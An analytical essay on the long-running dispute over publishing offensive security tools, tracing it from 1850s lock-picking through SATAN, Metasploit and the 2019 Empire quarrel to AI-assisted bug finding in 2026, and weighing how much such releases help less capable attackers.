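# Publishing offensive security tools: the marginal-uplift argument and the gains to less capable attackers

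## What offensive security tools are and how the dispute over publishing them began

Offensive security tools (OSTs) are programs that carry out or simulate part of a computer intrusion and are published or sold for authorised testing. Organisations pay testers to attack the organisations' networks, and the testers need software that does what an intruder's software does. Much of this software is free to download, so criminals and spies use it too. Security researchers have argued since at least the early 1990s about how much attack knowledge to make public, and they have recently begun to argue about software that uses AI agents to automate stages of an attack.

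### Terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets an outsider do something the owner did not intend. A patch is the vendor's fix to the software, and it protects only the machines whose owners install it. Exploit code is working code that takes advantage of a specific flaw, and a proof of concept is a minimal version written to show that the flaw is real. HD Moore, founder of the Metasploit project, told Greenemeier in *Q&A* (2006) that an exploit triggers the bug and injects a payload, and that the payload is whatever happens after that.

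An exploit framework packages many exploits and supporting functions behind one interface, so that the user can choose an attack instead of writing one. Post-exploitation tools help someone already inside a network collect passwords, map the network and move to other machines. A famous example is Mimikatz, which extracts passwords from Windows computers. A command-and-control framework lets its user direct compromised machines remotely. In *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, Patrick Fussell, who runs IBM's simulated attacks on clients, writes that attackers have used common command-and-control frameworks in ransomware operations, and that state intruders adopted Mimikatz almost as soon as it came out.

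The legitimate users are penetration testers and red teams. A penetration tester tries to break into a system with the owner's permission and reports the weaknesses that let them in. A red team is authorised to attack an organisation to test its defences, usually including whether the defenders (the "blue team") notice the attack.

It is hard to say exactly which programs are OSTs, because legitimate software can share features with attack tools. *Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?*, a December 2019 outline of the arguments, notes that antivirus products need concealment and that Skype relied on encrypted tunnelling. In practice, a program counts as an OST largely because its author or users describe it as one.

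### Flaws, exploits and general tools

Researchers can publish three different things, which people on both sides of the dispute conflate. Disclosing a flaw means telling the public which product has it, how serious it is and what to do about it. Publishing exploit code gives people a working way to exploit that one flaw, but the code stops working on each machine once its owner installs the patch. Publishing a general tool gives people a program that works across many flaws, or that relies on weak settings and stolen passwords rather than software flaws, so no single patch can stop it from working.

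In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001), Scott Culp, then manager of Microsoft's Security Response Center, wanted researchers to keep announcing flaws once a patch was ready, but objected to step-by-step instructions for exploiting them. He approved of tools that test whether a system has a given flaw if only a legitimate administrator could use them, and thought researchers should not build the others.

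Exploits and tools also differ in practice. Moore (2010), in *Metasploit and Money*, recalled that after six months of work he had found the same defects in almost all public exploit code. Exploit writers left out the conditions under which their code worked and tied it to particular versions of the target, which made a typical proof of concept useless to a professional tester. Anyone who wanted to use it had to know enough to repair it. A framework whose developers have already made the repairs therefore gives a beginner much more than the original exploit did, even though the flaw and the method were already public.

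### The capability ladder

How much publishing a tool matters depends on who downloads it. Security people commonly rank attackers by skill and resources on a capability ladder. Farmer and Venema's 1993 paper, *Improving the Security of Your Site by Breaking Into it*, described two rungs. On the bottom rung was a bored youth with all night to guess passwords from a list. On the top rung was the "uebercracker", who finds flaws himself, writes his own programs, picks his targets for a purpose and covers his tracks. To understand the present dispute, we need to divide attackers into three groups.

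Novices have time but lack skill. According to IBM's Fussell, before there were capable AI models, a less experienced attacker who read about a new technique still had to set up a lab, work through the failures and practise, and defenders could use that delay.

Organised criminals can learn or hire the skill to build attack tools, but they have limited time and money. A gang that pays developers to build an attack framework has less to spend on finding victims and collecting ransoms. The central argument of *Adding to the Dialogue*, a blog essay on the 2019 quarrel, is that financially motivated attackers would build their own tools if they had to, but would have to give up something else to do it.

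State agencies usually have skill, time and money, but they can lack deniability. If investigators have only ever seen one agency use a certain tool, finding it on a victim's network suggests that agency was responsible. An agency can avoid this by using a tool that anyone can download. The 2019 outline lists "free and deniable capabilities" among the things publication gives attackers.

These are the usual cases, and they overlap considerably. *Adding to the Dialogue* separates state-type groups from criminals by motive alone, because the two share techniques and sometimes people. The dispute is over marginal uplift, the extra harm an attacker can do because of a release, compared with what the same attacker could have done without it. Marginal uplift can be close to zero for an agency and large for a novice, so a single figure for the harm done by a release would be misleading.

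### Locks and mailing lists

The dispute is older than computers. In 1851, the American locksmith A. C. Hobbs picked English locks by Bramah and Chubb that the public had thought secure. *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*, published two years later by Hobbs and Dodd, opened with a defence of discussing such weaknesses in print. Hobbs and Dodd wrote that many well-meaning people feared open discussion would show others how to be dishonest. They replied that "Rogues are very keen in their profession" and already knew more than any book could teach them, but honest owners could not protect themselves against a weakness nobody had told them about. They compared this to press reports on watered-down milk, which made customers more cautious without teaching milkmen anything new.

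Price, in *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys*, took the other side, complaining that Hobbs had "taught every lock-picker in England how to do it". Price also wrote that the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had explained the method nearly twenty years earlier, but that very few people knew, "fortunately for our safes". His complaint was therefore that Hobbs had drawn attention to knowledge that was already public. The distinction between making information public and getting people to notice it recurs in almost every later stage of the dispute.

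Using the method also took tools, dexterity and time. Price limited his claim to lock-pickers who had the right tools and enough dexterity. Hobbs himself had needed sixteen days to pick the Bramah lock, according to a notice in the 1868 edition of the treatise, and another man gave up on a different Bramah after a year of evenings. The defenders gained too, as the Bramah firm refitted its challenge lock with its current improvements and, as Price records, put it back on display.

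Computer security went through the same argument on mailing lists. Early lists were partly closed; Neil Gorsuch ran a semi-private one, nicknamed Zardoz, from 1989 to 1991. Anyone could subscribe to Bugtraq, and Solar Designer (2020), in *Re: the Bugtraq list archives before 2000*, recommended a public archive of it that goes back to November 1993. In its welcome message, Bugtraq (1995) promised new members detailed discussion of security holes in Unix, including "how to exploit, and what to do to fix them". This policy became known as full disclosure. By December 1994 members were arguing about it so often that Hartman (1994), in *full-disclosure list*, offered to set up a separate list for the argument.

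### SATAN, 1995

The dispute had mostly been about publishing information until Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema announced a tool called SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks. It scanned a network, listed the weaknesses it found and explained how to fix them, but did not break in. Venema called it "a two-edged sword" in a statement that Dietz (1995) passed on to other administrators in *Summary*. He said that intruders already had more capable tools, and that he and Farmer had such tools too but did not intend to release them.

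They released it in stages, to selected expert sites in February 1995, to selected major sites in March and to everybody on 5 April. They would not restrict it permanently to people they trusted. They argued in *Philosophical Musings*, a page of SATAN's documentation, that undesirable people obtain such tools anyway, while arbitrary limits shut out people with a legitimate need. Undesirable people had obtained copies before the public release. In March, *"SATAN" SECURITY SOFTWARE* (Roed, 1995) summarised newspaper reports that the intruder Kevin Mitnick, whom the FBI had arrested the month before, had stolen a copy from Farmer's account at an internet provider. Mitnick was highly skilled, so the theft is little evidence that novices could get the tool, but Christopher Klaus, who wrote a rival scanner, reported the same month that someone had pointed readers of a hacker newsgroup to an old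 copy on a public server.

The CERT Coordination Center (1995), an incident-response team at Carnegie Mellon University, examined a test version of SATAN and warned administrators before its release. Its staff wrote that the flaws SATAN looked for were not new, but that a "widely available, easy-to-use tool" for finding them raised the threat to sites that had not fixed them. They also expected that others might add code to it for breaking into systems. This is a more careful version of Price's complaint, and still about the clearest short statement of why a tool can matter when the underlying facts are public.

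Press reaction was less measured, with one industry newspaper likening SATAN's release to "mailing assault rifles to 5,000 random homes" (quoted in Brown (1995), *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet*). Farmer lost his job at Silicon Graphics over the release. He told Farrow (2014), in *Interview with Dan Farmer*, that the company offered to let him release SATAN to its customers only, turn it into a product or drop it, and that he walked out.

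The predicted wave of attacks did not arrive. Ley (1995), *Re: SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE*, a Bugtraq exchange from five days after the release, includes a jeer at the "hordes of hackers" who had failed to appear and a remark that the program needed 32 megabytes of memory, a lot for the time. SATAN also ran only on Unix, which few people outside universities and large companies had. Five quiet days would prove little anyway, especially since most novices could not have run the program.

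### Worms and Metasploit

In 2001 self-spreading programs such as Code Red and Nimda did far more damage than SATAN ever had. Culp blamed supporters of full disclosure. He wrote that every major worm that year used a flaw for which somebody had published step-by-step instructions, and that some contained exploit code identical to the published code. He conceded that good programmers would go on writing worms whatever researchers did, but complained that "even relative novices" now could too. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier replied the next month in Crypto-Gram's *Full Disclosure* (2001), defending open publication and accusing Microsoft of leading a campaign to restrict it. Others thought that Bugtraq itself had become less committed to full disclosure. In July 2002 Rose announced an unmoderated rival, Full-Disclosure, in *New security mailing list.. full-disclosure*.

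Moore released the first public version of Metasploit on 6 October 2003, free and under an open-source licence (Moore, 2003, *MetaSploit Exploit Framework v1.0*). The package included working attacks, which Farmer and Venema had declined to put in theirs. It started with 11 exploits. Moore counted 156 in October 2006, and Rapid7 (2012), the security company that by then owned the project, announced the thousandth in December 2012.

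Moore remembered professionals at first dismissing version 2.0 as a "script kiddie tool", meaning one for novices who run programs that other people wrote. Hachman (2004), in *Open-Source Exploit Tool*, reported from a conference demonstration that using it was as easy as "point, click, root", where root means full control of a machine. Moore told Greenemeier in 2006 that the team had first wanted a tool only for "people who know what they're doing", but was now planning a graphical interface because nine in ten users ran it on Windows, where it worked less well. He also had a defensive reason for making it easier to use, saying in Dark Reading's *HD Moore Unplugged* that he wanted administrators to be able to judge whether they needed a patch without being experts in exploits. It is hard to see how such a tool could be kept from intruders who were equally inexpert.

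He argued that exploits should be published because testers cannot work without them, makers of detection software need them to write reliable signatures, and administrators have no other way to check that a patch has worked. Moore recalled in Rapid7's *Discovering a New Path in Asset Discovery* (2019) that in the early days many people had questioned whether using Metasploit should be legal. The industry came to accept the tool, and Rapid7 bought it in 2009.

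### The quarrel of 2019 and 2020

In a 2017 conference talk, *Good tools gone bad*, Wisniewski warned that red-team tools were helping adversaries mount advanced attacks faster than many defenders could cope with. Two years later, a public argument broke out on Twitter. According to Miessler, the security strategist Richard Bejtlich saw that people updating Empire, a free post-exploitation framework, were also predicting that intruders would keep using it, and he asked why anyone would improve it. The researcher Amit Serper answered that red teams exist to make blue teams better, and that state-backed groups deprived of Empire would write something unknown instead. Andrew Thompson, who worked at the incident-response firm Mandiant, then published a blog post against unrestricted release, which introduced many readers to the term "offensive security tools".

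Later writers kept Thompson's term. *Adding to the Dialogue* adopted his definitions and told readers to read his post first, because some of his opponents were asking whether Windows was an OST too. The reply *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* (2019) also used the term but rejected nearly everything else in his post, and treated the dispute as a continuation of the old disclosure debate. In January 2020, Caudill wrote in *Utilitarian Nightmare* that the argument had mostly died down on Twitter, but he still asked whether it is ethical to release tools that let attackers use flaws they could not otherwise have used.

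Supporters of publication argue that capable attackers would build such tools anyway, so releasing them adds little to the harm those attackers can do. They also say that testers and defenders need the same tools to be public so they can find weaknesses and learn what an attack looks like.

Critics argue that publishing a tool gives it to the many attackers who could not have built it and saves the others the work of building it. They say most organisations cannot improve their defences quickly enough to offset these gains.

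## The argument that capable adversaries would build the tools anyway

The claim that capable attackers do not need published tools is older than computing. Hobbs and Dodd made it about lock-pickers in 1853, Venema made it about SATAN, and Serper made it about Empire in the 2019 quarrel. Written out in steps, the modern version goes like this:

1. The most capable attackers already have the capability, or could build it.
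2. Releasing a tool with that capability therefore changes little for them.
3. Defenders learn from the release what is possible and how to stop it.
4. So the release does more good than harm, and is justified.

In *Security community tools help intruders*, Bejtlich writes that testers usually argue that they are "simply recreating capabilities already known" to the best intrusion groups, and that defenders who see those capabilities can work out how to counter them. Bejtlich is a critic, but his summary matches what Venema and Serper said themselves.

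Step 2 is about a small number of very good attackers, but step 4 is about everybody. Culp more or less accepted the first two steps in 2001, but still opposed publishing instructions because of what novices could do with them. You can believe everything the supporters say about capable attackers and still think a particular release was a mistake.

### Adding up the harm

It helps to write down the whole sum. Over a year, a release changes the harm from attacks by this much:

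> change in harm = the sum, over every group of attackers, of [number of attackers × (attacks per attacker with the release − attacks per attacker without it) × loss per attack] − losses prevented by better defence

The subtraction inside the round brackets is the counterfactual comparison, and it has to be made separately for each group. The number of attackers has to include people who would make no attacks without the tool, since a release may turn some of them into attackers. For simplicity, the formula uses the same loss per attack with and without the tool. If a tool makes each attack more damaging or easier to catch, the loss has to change too.

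Steps 1 and 2 of the argument set the difference for the top group close to zero but give no value for any other group. Step 3 implies that the last term is positive, but not how large it is.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 50 highly capable attackers and 5,000 less capable ones, and that someone publishes a tool that hardly helps the first group but helps the second a lot.

| Invented example | Top attackers | Lesser attackers | Total |
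|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 50 | 5,000 | 5,050 |
| Attacks per attacker per year, without release | 20 | 0.2 | |
| Attacks per attacker per year, with release | 20.2 | 0.3 | |
| Loss per attack | $5m | $0.2m | |
| Annual harm without release | $5,000m | $200m | $5,200m |
| Annual harm with release | $5,050m | $300m | $5,350m |
| Increase | $50m | $100m | $150m |

Two thirds of the harm added by the release comes from the lesser attackers, whose attacks rise by half. The top attackers do nearly all of the damage with or without the release, but it raises their attacks by only 1%. Even if their attacks did not increase at all, as people who make this argument suggest, the release would still add $100m of harm a year.

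For the release to break even, defenders must then prevent $150m of losses a year that they would not otherwise have prevented. That is only 2.8% of the $5,350m total. But if the lessons from the tool protect only the lesser attackers' victims, defenders must prevent half of those victims' $300m losses. Protection could be limited in this way if the top attackers changed their methods as soon as defenders learned to catch the public tool, while everyone else carried on using it.

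If a tool is so demanding that only experts can run it, the second column of the table shows no increase, and the argument holds more or less as its supporters state it. The argument is therefore much stronger for some tools than for others, and a general defence of publishing also has to cover tools that are easy to use.

Caudill approached the same question as a utilitarian, someone who holds that the right action is the one that produces the most good overall. He took from the theory that a researcher's own interests count no more than anyone else's, that security matters only through its effect on people's happiness, and that good motives do not excuse a bad result. He also borrowed criteria from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who proposed judging an action by how strong the resulting happiness is, how long it lasts, how certain and how soon it is, whether it leads to more happiness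 or to unhappiness later, and how many people it reaches.

Caudill turned this into questions for a researcher who is about to release a tool. The first is whether "an attacker of average skill" could work out how to exploit the flaw without it. Unlike the usual test, this one accounts for tools that are useless to a state agency but still help less skilled attackers. He also asked whether a patch exists and users have had time to install it, whether people can tell if they are affected without a tool, whether withholding the tool would delay patching or give users a false sense of security, and whether there is some way to protect users without giving attackers everything. A researcher can usually do something between publishing a finished tool and keeping quiet, so a release that looks better than silence might still look worse than publishing a warning and a way to check for the problem.

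Bentham's list also includes certainty and timing, which a yearly sum leaves out. Attackers can use a tool the day they download it, but defenders have to study it, find money and change their systems, which some never do. Bejtlich notes that testers themselves promise better security in the medium and long term.

Caudill gave no weights for his questions and did not claim that they settle hard cases. His own example was an article explaining how to break the encryption in a piece of ransomware, including every mistake its author had made. Victims might use the article to recover their files, but the ransomware's author could also use it to fix the mistakes. Caudill had expected the article to do more good than harm, and years later he was still not sure that publishing it had been ethical. A more basic objection to adding up the gains and losses from a release is that they may fall on different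 people. A small clinic that loses its records gets nothing from a bank's improved defences. Under Caudill's impartial sum, that trade is acceptable if the bank gains enough, but many people would disagree.

### How often two parties find the same flaw

The claim that capable adversaries would have built a tool anyway is hard to test, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the researcher had kept it private. Researchers have instead studied how often separate parties find the same flaw, a narrower question for which records exist. The two main studies from before capable AI models, both from 2017, had rather different results.

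In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied records of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, held by a private group that finds flaws and builds exploits for them. All were for zero-day flaws, meaning flaws that had no public patch. They thought the collection was fairly similar to what a sophisticated state might hold.

Ablon and Bogart then checked how many of these flaws outsiders had found and made public, which was about 40% over the whole period. But an organisation with a stock of exploits would presumably discard those whose flaws had become public, so they also divided the period into shorter intervals and, in each one, counted only flaws that had still been secret at the start. Outsiders disclosed 5.76% of these in the median year and 0.87% in the median 90 days. The yearly rate varied widely, with a standard deviation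 of 6.79 percentage points. They estimated from the 127 exploits with usable dates that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before somebody discloses the flaw it uses.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used public and company records to count how many of 2,679 software flaws at least two different parties had reported. The flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, were in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. The revised paper, which excludes duplicates that Google's testing software generated automatically, gives an overall rate of 12.7%, with 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. The rate for OpenSSL was only 3.5%, or 2 flaws out of 57, but the project's records were patchy. Those records list just one finder for Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that two teams found within days of each other.

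The gap between the studies is largest over short periods. After three months, second parties had reported about 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android ones, compared with 0.87% in the RAND study. This is partly because the studies compared different people. Herr and colleagues counted pairs of people who both told the vendor, often while many others were searching the same product for rewards. Ablon and Bogart compared one expert group's secret stock of flaws, picked for their usefulness in real operations, with everything that later became public. Herr and colleagues said they could not tell how far their rates applied to the flaws that intelligence agencies hold. They did mention the Shadow Brokers' leak of US National Security Agency tools. Of five serious flaws in the leak, someone else had already found one, and its vendor had patched it. They advised readers to treat that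 20% sceptically, since nobody outside the agency knows what share of its flaws leaked.

The true rates are probably higher than the 5.76% and 12.7% that the two studies reported, but nobody knows by how much. On his blog, hboeck objected that RAND could not know how many of the flaws outsiders had discovered, because that would require access to the secret finds of everyone in the business. RAND could see only the finds that people disclosed. Herr and colleagues had a similar problem, since almost nobody reports a flaw once a patch is out, and criminals do not report flaws at all.

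Even so, the figures count against a strong version of the argument. If top attackers already knew most of what researchers find, one would expect more overlap. When a researcher publishes an exploit for an unpatched flaw, it is probably new to most capable attackers as well as to novices.

Two things limit what these studies show. First, attackers can use any flaw that gets them in. An agency that has never found a particular hole in Chrome may have three others, in which case a new exploit adds little to what it can do. The studies measured overlap between lists of flaws, and two parties whose lists barely overlap may both be able to break in. Second, the studies provide very little evidence about general tools. Attackers who lack a particular command-and-control framework don't rediscover it as they might a flaw, but write another program that does the same job. Whether they would do so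 depends on their skill, their budget and what else they could spend the time on.

### Rediscovery with AI

In 2026, maintainers of widely used software began to describe a pattern very different from the 2017 figures. Willison (2026) reproduced a comment by Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Tarreau said the kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week two years earlier to between five and ten a day by early 2026, most of them correct. Every day, the list also received reports of the same bug from different people using different AI tools, which he said had "never happened before".

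Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, told contributors in May that anyone who found a bug with AI should assume somebody else had too, according to Security Boulevard's *Torvalds Offers Guidance as AI Bug Reports Clog Up Linux Security Workflow* (2026). In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026) estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in the file-sharing software Samba were reported more than once. He was replying to Clemens Lang of Red Hat, who had seen independent groups using language models report the same flaw during its embargo, while maintainers kept it secret to prepare a fix.

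Bagnall's figure of a third is far above the 12.7% from Herr and colleagues, but the two are not really comparable. Bagnall's is one developer's impression and covers all valid security bugs, whereas Herr and colleagues looked mainly at the most serious. Less serious bugs seem to attract more duplicates. Years before Bagnall's estimate, the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that its duplicate rate was 16.9% in the top tier of severity and 28.1% in the next one down. Tarreau's before-and-after comparison is better evidence of a change because it draws on a single list.

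*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how repeatable these searches are. The researchers took 95 publicly known flaws that an AI system from their company, AISLE, had found in eight open-source projects. They gave the vulnerable code to ten cheap, non-frontier models and asked them to find flaws, without describing the known ones. After four attempts, the best model had found 65 of the 95, and the best open-weight model had found 62. Across all attempts, the ten models together found 85.

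This probably overstates how easily an outsider would find the same flaws from scratch. Simecek and colleagues pointed the models to between one and seven files that included the flawed one, so the models did not have to search a whole project. The median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript code but only 31% of those in C, the language of the encryption libraries and web servers in the set. But an attacker with a frontier model might do better than any of the ten models tested.

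A single attempt is less reliable, finding on average 68% of what the same model found in four. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) reports similar variation from running each model twice over the same code. Of the flaws found at least once, between 35% and 83% were found both times. So two people using the same model can easily get different lists of flaws.

That is consistent with what the kernel maintainers say, because many people are searching. Suppose twenty other people examine the same code, and each has a one in ten chance of finding a particular flaw. If their searches are independent, the chance that at least one finds it is 88%. In practice the figure would be lower, because the searches are not independent: people use the same few models and miss the same things. Still, it is much more likely that somebody will find a flaw than that a given attacker will.

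What attackers would find anyway also depends on which model they have. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) tested seven models on finding unknown bugs in the core of Windows. The best, a flagship model labelled SoL, found 116. The three open-weight models found between 13 and 19 each, so each missed at least 97 of SoL's bugs. An attacker who can run only an open-weight model would not have found most of those bugs, at least not with the same amount of searching.

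Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* tells people to treat any bug they find with AI as public, because such bugs tend to reach several researchers at once, "often on the same day". Others are probably already working on exploits, so keeping the bug private "would protect nobody". But it also tells reporters never to post a reproducer, the code that triggers the bug, in public, and to send it privately to the maintainers instead. The maintainers thus accept the "anyway" argument for disclosing that a bug exists, but not for publishing code that makes it easy to exploit. Their position makes sense if they are worried partly about attackers who could read about a bug but not manage to exploit it without that code.

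### When "anyway" means "later"

Even if an attacker would certainly have built a tool, building it would have taken time. Releasing the tool lets the attacker use it sooner, which adds the extra harm they do before they would have finished their own.

In the invented example, the release adds $50m a year to the harm that top attackers do. If they could have built the same tool themselves in 22 days, the release adds only about $3m of harm in total, because after that they would have had the tool anyway. If the lesser attackers would have waited two years for someone else to release an equivalent, their extra $100m a year comes to $200m. Both groups would have got the tool eventually, but dismissing the harm for that reason leaves out the lesser attackers' $200m, which is nearly all of the total.

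The researchers in Ablon and Bogart's study took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw they already knew about into a fully working exploit. They finished almost a third of their exploits within a week and 71% within a month, though one in ten took more than 90 days and the slowest took 955. They were specialists, often working on systems they had attacked before and reusing parts from earlier exploits. They also said that finding a flaw generally took longer than exploiting it.

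The likely delay depends heavily on what the researcher publishes. When a vendor has announced and patched a flaw, a skilled team can probably write its own exploit within weeks, so publishing one saves that team very little time. When the flaw is still secret, the delay may be years, judging by the lifespans of the exploits RAND studied. For a large framework, the delay is however long an attacker would take to write and debug one, and many attackers would never manage it.

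A delay helps defenders more in some of these cases than in others. A month's delay before exploit code appears gives owners a month to install a patch. No single patch can stop a general tool, so a month's delay only postpones attacks by a month unless defenders use the time to change something. Delays may also be getting shorter. Bagnall pointed out that language models make it easier to work out an exploit from a patch or an announcement. He thought this made it more important for everyone to patch at the same time, at least for those worried about "opportunistic low-skill attacks".

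Supporters of publishing who discount the harm because attackers would soon have built and used the tool anyway must also discount the benefit, which they do not always notice. Defenders would soon have encountered the tool in those attacks and studied it then. The benefit of publishing is therefore limited to teaching defenders earlier and sparing the victims they would otherwise have learned from. That may still be a large benefit, particularly when the attackers would have used the tool undetected for years.

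### Why capable attackers use free tools

Bejtlich writes that incident-response firms such as Mandiant regularly find top groups using public tools, which one might not expect if those groups had no need of them. He suggests that the groups either have their own tools but don't use them, or never had such tools and adopted the public ones when they came out. He does not claim to know which explanation is right, but the second would undermine step 1 of the argument. Bejtlich thinks that public researchers are now as good as many top groups, or better, in which case at least some releases give those groups something they did not have.

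The first explanation fits step 1 but counts against step 2, because a group that sets aside its own tools for a public one must gain something by doing so. One gain is money. Bejtlich argues that public tools have "radically" cut what intruders spend on research and development.

The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) describes how Paul Litvak of the Israeli security company Intezer found evidence of this kind of use by tracing code from public tools into malware. Litvak's team compared the code of 80 open-source projects with thousands of malware samples that security companies had linked to particular groups, and added 29 script-based tools from published reports. They found users at every level of skill, from people who pasted in code they barely understood to groups that built public components neatly into their own software. Litvak thought that saving money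 mattered most to criminal gangs, which have smaller budgets than government groups.

For a government group, the bigger attraction may be deniability. Litvak's example was Turla, an espionage group that the US government links to Russian intelligence. Turla had used Metasploit for the first stage of its break-ins for about two years. If a break-in failed, the group could pull out, and investigators would find only traces of Metasploit. Turla could keep its private tools hidden until it knew it had got in.

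Turla could surely write its own program for that first stage, so step 1 of the argument is true of it. But it could not write one that thousands of other people also use, because that takes a public release. The claim that "they would build it anyway" therefore fails here even for the most capable attackers, because they want a tool that is not their own.

A group that is harder to identify faces less risk of indictments and sanctions, which Bejtlich cites as a reason to care about attribution, so it may attack more targets or riskier ones. Nobody seems to have measured how much extra harm results. In the invented example, these attacks would be part of the 0.2 extra attacks a year by each top attacker. That increase is "close to zero" next to the 20 attacks each already carries out, but it accounts for a third of the added harm because each attack costs $5m.

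Serper argued in 2019 that without Empire, state groups would write tools that defenders had never seen, and Litvak's work gives this some support. His team wrote rules to detect code from public tools, and in June 2020 they used one public library as a clue to find many samples of malware from the North Korean group Lazarus that almost no security product had flagged. If Lazarus had written that part itself, the team would have had nothing to search for. So a public tool can make a capable attacker harder to name but easier to notice. A victim who mainly wants the intruder out could benefit from that trade-off, and public tools might even leave the most capable attackers worse off. But Litvak told The Daily Swig that hard data on the benefits was missing. He had particular doubts about command-and-control frameworks and remote-access tools, because they give an intruder nearly everything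 needed for the next break-in.

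## Why critics say less capable attackers gain most

Critics of publication worry less about groups like Turla, which used Metasploit to hide its identity, than about attackers who could never have built such a tool. Bejtlich's version of this worry, which he calls "the proliferation argument", starts from the claim that the best intrusion groups are few and do not attack everyone. Suppose a spy agency uses a new way of moving through corporate networks against foreign ministries and defence contractors. A dental practice is safe from that technique because the only people who know it have no interest in dentists. If a researcher then publishes a tool that does the same thing, every group can use it, down to what Bejtlich calls "the lowest financially-motivated criminals", some of whom would hold a dentist's records to ransom.

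Bejtlich says he could probably accept the testers' main claims, including that their work improves security over time, without weakening this argument. He thinks testers use the new tool on their clients, who learn from it and fix their weaknesses, while criminals use it on other organisations. Those organisations find out about the tool by being attacked, if they notice the attack.

Bejtlich's premise that top groups attack few targets is truer of spies than of criminals. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), Mandiant's yearly report on the break-ins it investigates, lists GOLDVEIN.JAVA as the malware the company's staff saw most often in 2025. Skilled extortionists had used it in a large campaign against Oracle's business software, apparently starting before Oracle had a patch for the flaw they exploited. If a group like that already has a technique, publishing it exposes fewer new victims than his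 argument implies.

### Thompson's essay

In a post that Miessler reproduced in *Comparing Offensive Security Tooling and Gun Control*, Thompson wrote that offensive security serves the interests of security and that the tools help it do so, but that releasing them on the public internet "is not the best way to do it". He was blunter in his essay, where he found "no viable justification" for making such tools open source, according to *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"*.

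He described a threat as a combination of motive, opportunity and capability. He counted a newly discovered flaw as an opportunity for attackers, and a tool that exploits it automatically as a capability. He first made the point about attackers' limited resources that appears in *Adding to the Dialogue*. He also did not think defenders could simply fix everything the tools exploit, because that might make a system useless to its own users too.

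For evidence, he drew on breaches that Mandiant had investigated. He said the group APT33 used Empire, Metasploit and Mimikatz. But APT33 is an espionage group, so this example is better evidence about the most capable attackers than about the least capable.

*Misconceptions* objected that Thompson had misidentified what counts as opportunity. For someone who wants to rob cash machines, the opportunity is an insecure cash machine, and both the tools and the know-how are capability. Understanding a flaw is therefore a capability, though a less developed one than having a working exploit. So anything that spreads understanding also helps attackers, including the incident reports that companies like Thompson's employer publish, from which other intruders can learn what works and what to avoid.

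There is some evidence for this reply. *Red Team Tools in the Hands of Cybercriminals and Nation States*, a study by Hilt and Zahravi for the security company Trend Micro, traces the origins of malware that a suspected Russian group used against the cryptocurrency industry. Elastic, which sells defensive software, had published an article about a weakness in antivirus products. Someone else wrote a public proof of concept based on the article, and the group modified that code to disable its victims' antivirus. The defender's article did contribute to the attack, but the group started from the code, even though it had enough skill to rewrite parts of it. Write-ups and tools both teach attackers, but a write-up takes much more skill to use, and a novice could have done very little with this one alone.

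### New attacks, earlier attacks and more attacks

A release can help less capable attackers in three ways, which add different amounts of harm.

Most seriously, a release may let somebody carry out an attack they could not have carried out before. In the formula in the previous section, that person's attacks without the release are zero, so the release accounts for all the harm they go on to do with it. Hilt and Zahravi make a claim of this kind about poorly funded governments, which they say can use free tools for operations "previously beyond their capabilities". They do not name a government for which this is true. To show that it is true of one, they would have to rule out that the government could have hired developers or bought a tool elsewhere.

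A release may also let attackers do something sooner, in which case it adds only the harm they do before they would have managed it anyway. At a conference in December 2017, two researchers described a way to disguise malicious code as a legitimate program, and other people soon posted working versions on GitHub, a site for sharing code. By April 2018, Kaspersky had found ransomware that used the technique. Hilt and Zahravi cite this as an example of attackers learning from posted code. Four months is quick, but the ransomware's developers could have worked from the conference talk, so the posted versions may have saved them months of work or none.

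Finally, attackers may reach more victims because they spend less time on tools. For example, a gang of five might have two members who write software and three who each break into ten companies a year. If a free framework replaces the gang's own software and all five break into companies at that rate, the gang's victims rise from 30 to 50 a year. That is an increase of two thirds, even though the framework gives the gang no new capabilities. Thompson's point about limited resources concerns this kind of gain.

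Published tools would presumably give novices mostly new abilities, while for established gangs the main gain would be reaching more victims. The critics' case could therefore hold even if every novice who downloaded a framework gave up on it, as long as professional criminals of middling skill used it to save work.

### Who uses published tools

Litvak (2020) wrote in *VB2020*, when announcing his comparison of public tools with malware, that the dispute had gone on for years with very little evidence for either side. Attackers usually leave only the finished program on a victim's computer, and it looks quite different from the source code. So Litvak wrote software that compiled dozens of public attack libraries into the patterns they might leave in a finished program, which let him find borrowed code that no company had reported.

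The Daily Swig reports that attackers most often borrowed code for memory injection, which means running code inside a computer's memory, and for remote-access tools, which let an intruder control a machine from elsewhere. The most popular injection library was ReflectiveDllInjection, followed by MemoryModule. The most popular remote-access tools were Empire, PowerSploit and Quasar. The least skilled groups often forgot to remove text that revealed the code's source. A middle tier, mostly criminals, understood the tools well enough to customise them. State-sponsored groups accounted for most, but not all, of the most sophisticated use.

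Litvak's map supports the proliferation argument's claim that public tools reach attackers at every level of capability, but it does not show that the less capable ones gain most. His samples came from groups that security companies track, and those are unlikely to include a beginner who breaks into one small firm with an unmodified copy of Metasploit. The map therefore probably leaves out many of the attackers critics worry about most. It also records which groups used a tool but not how many victims they attacked with it.

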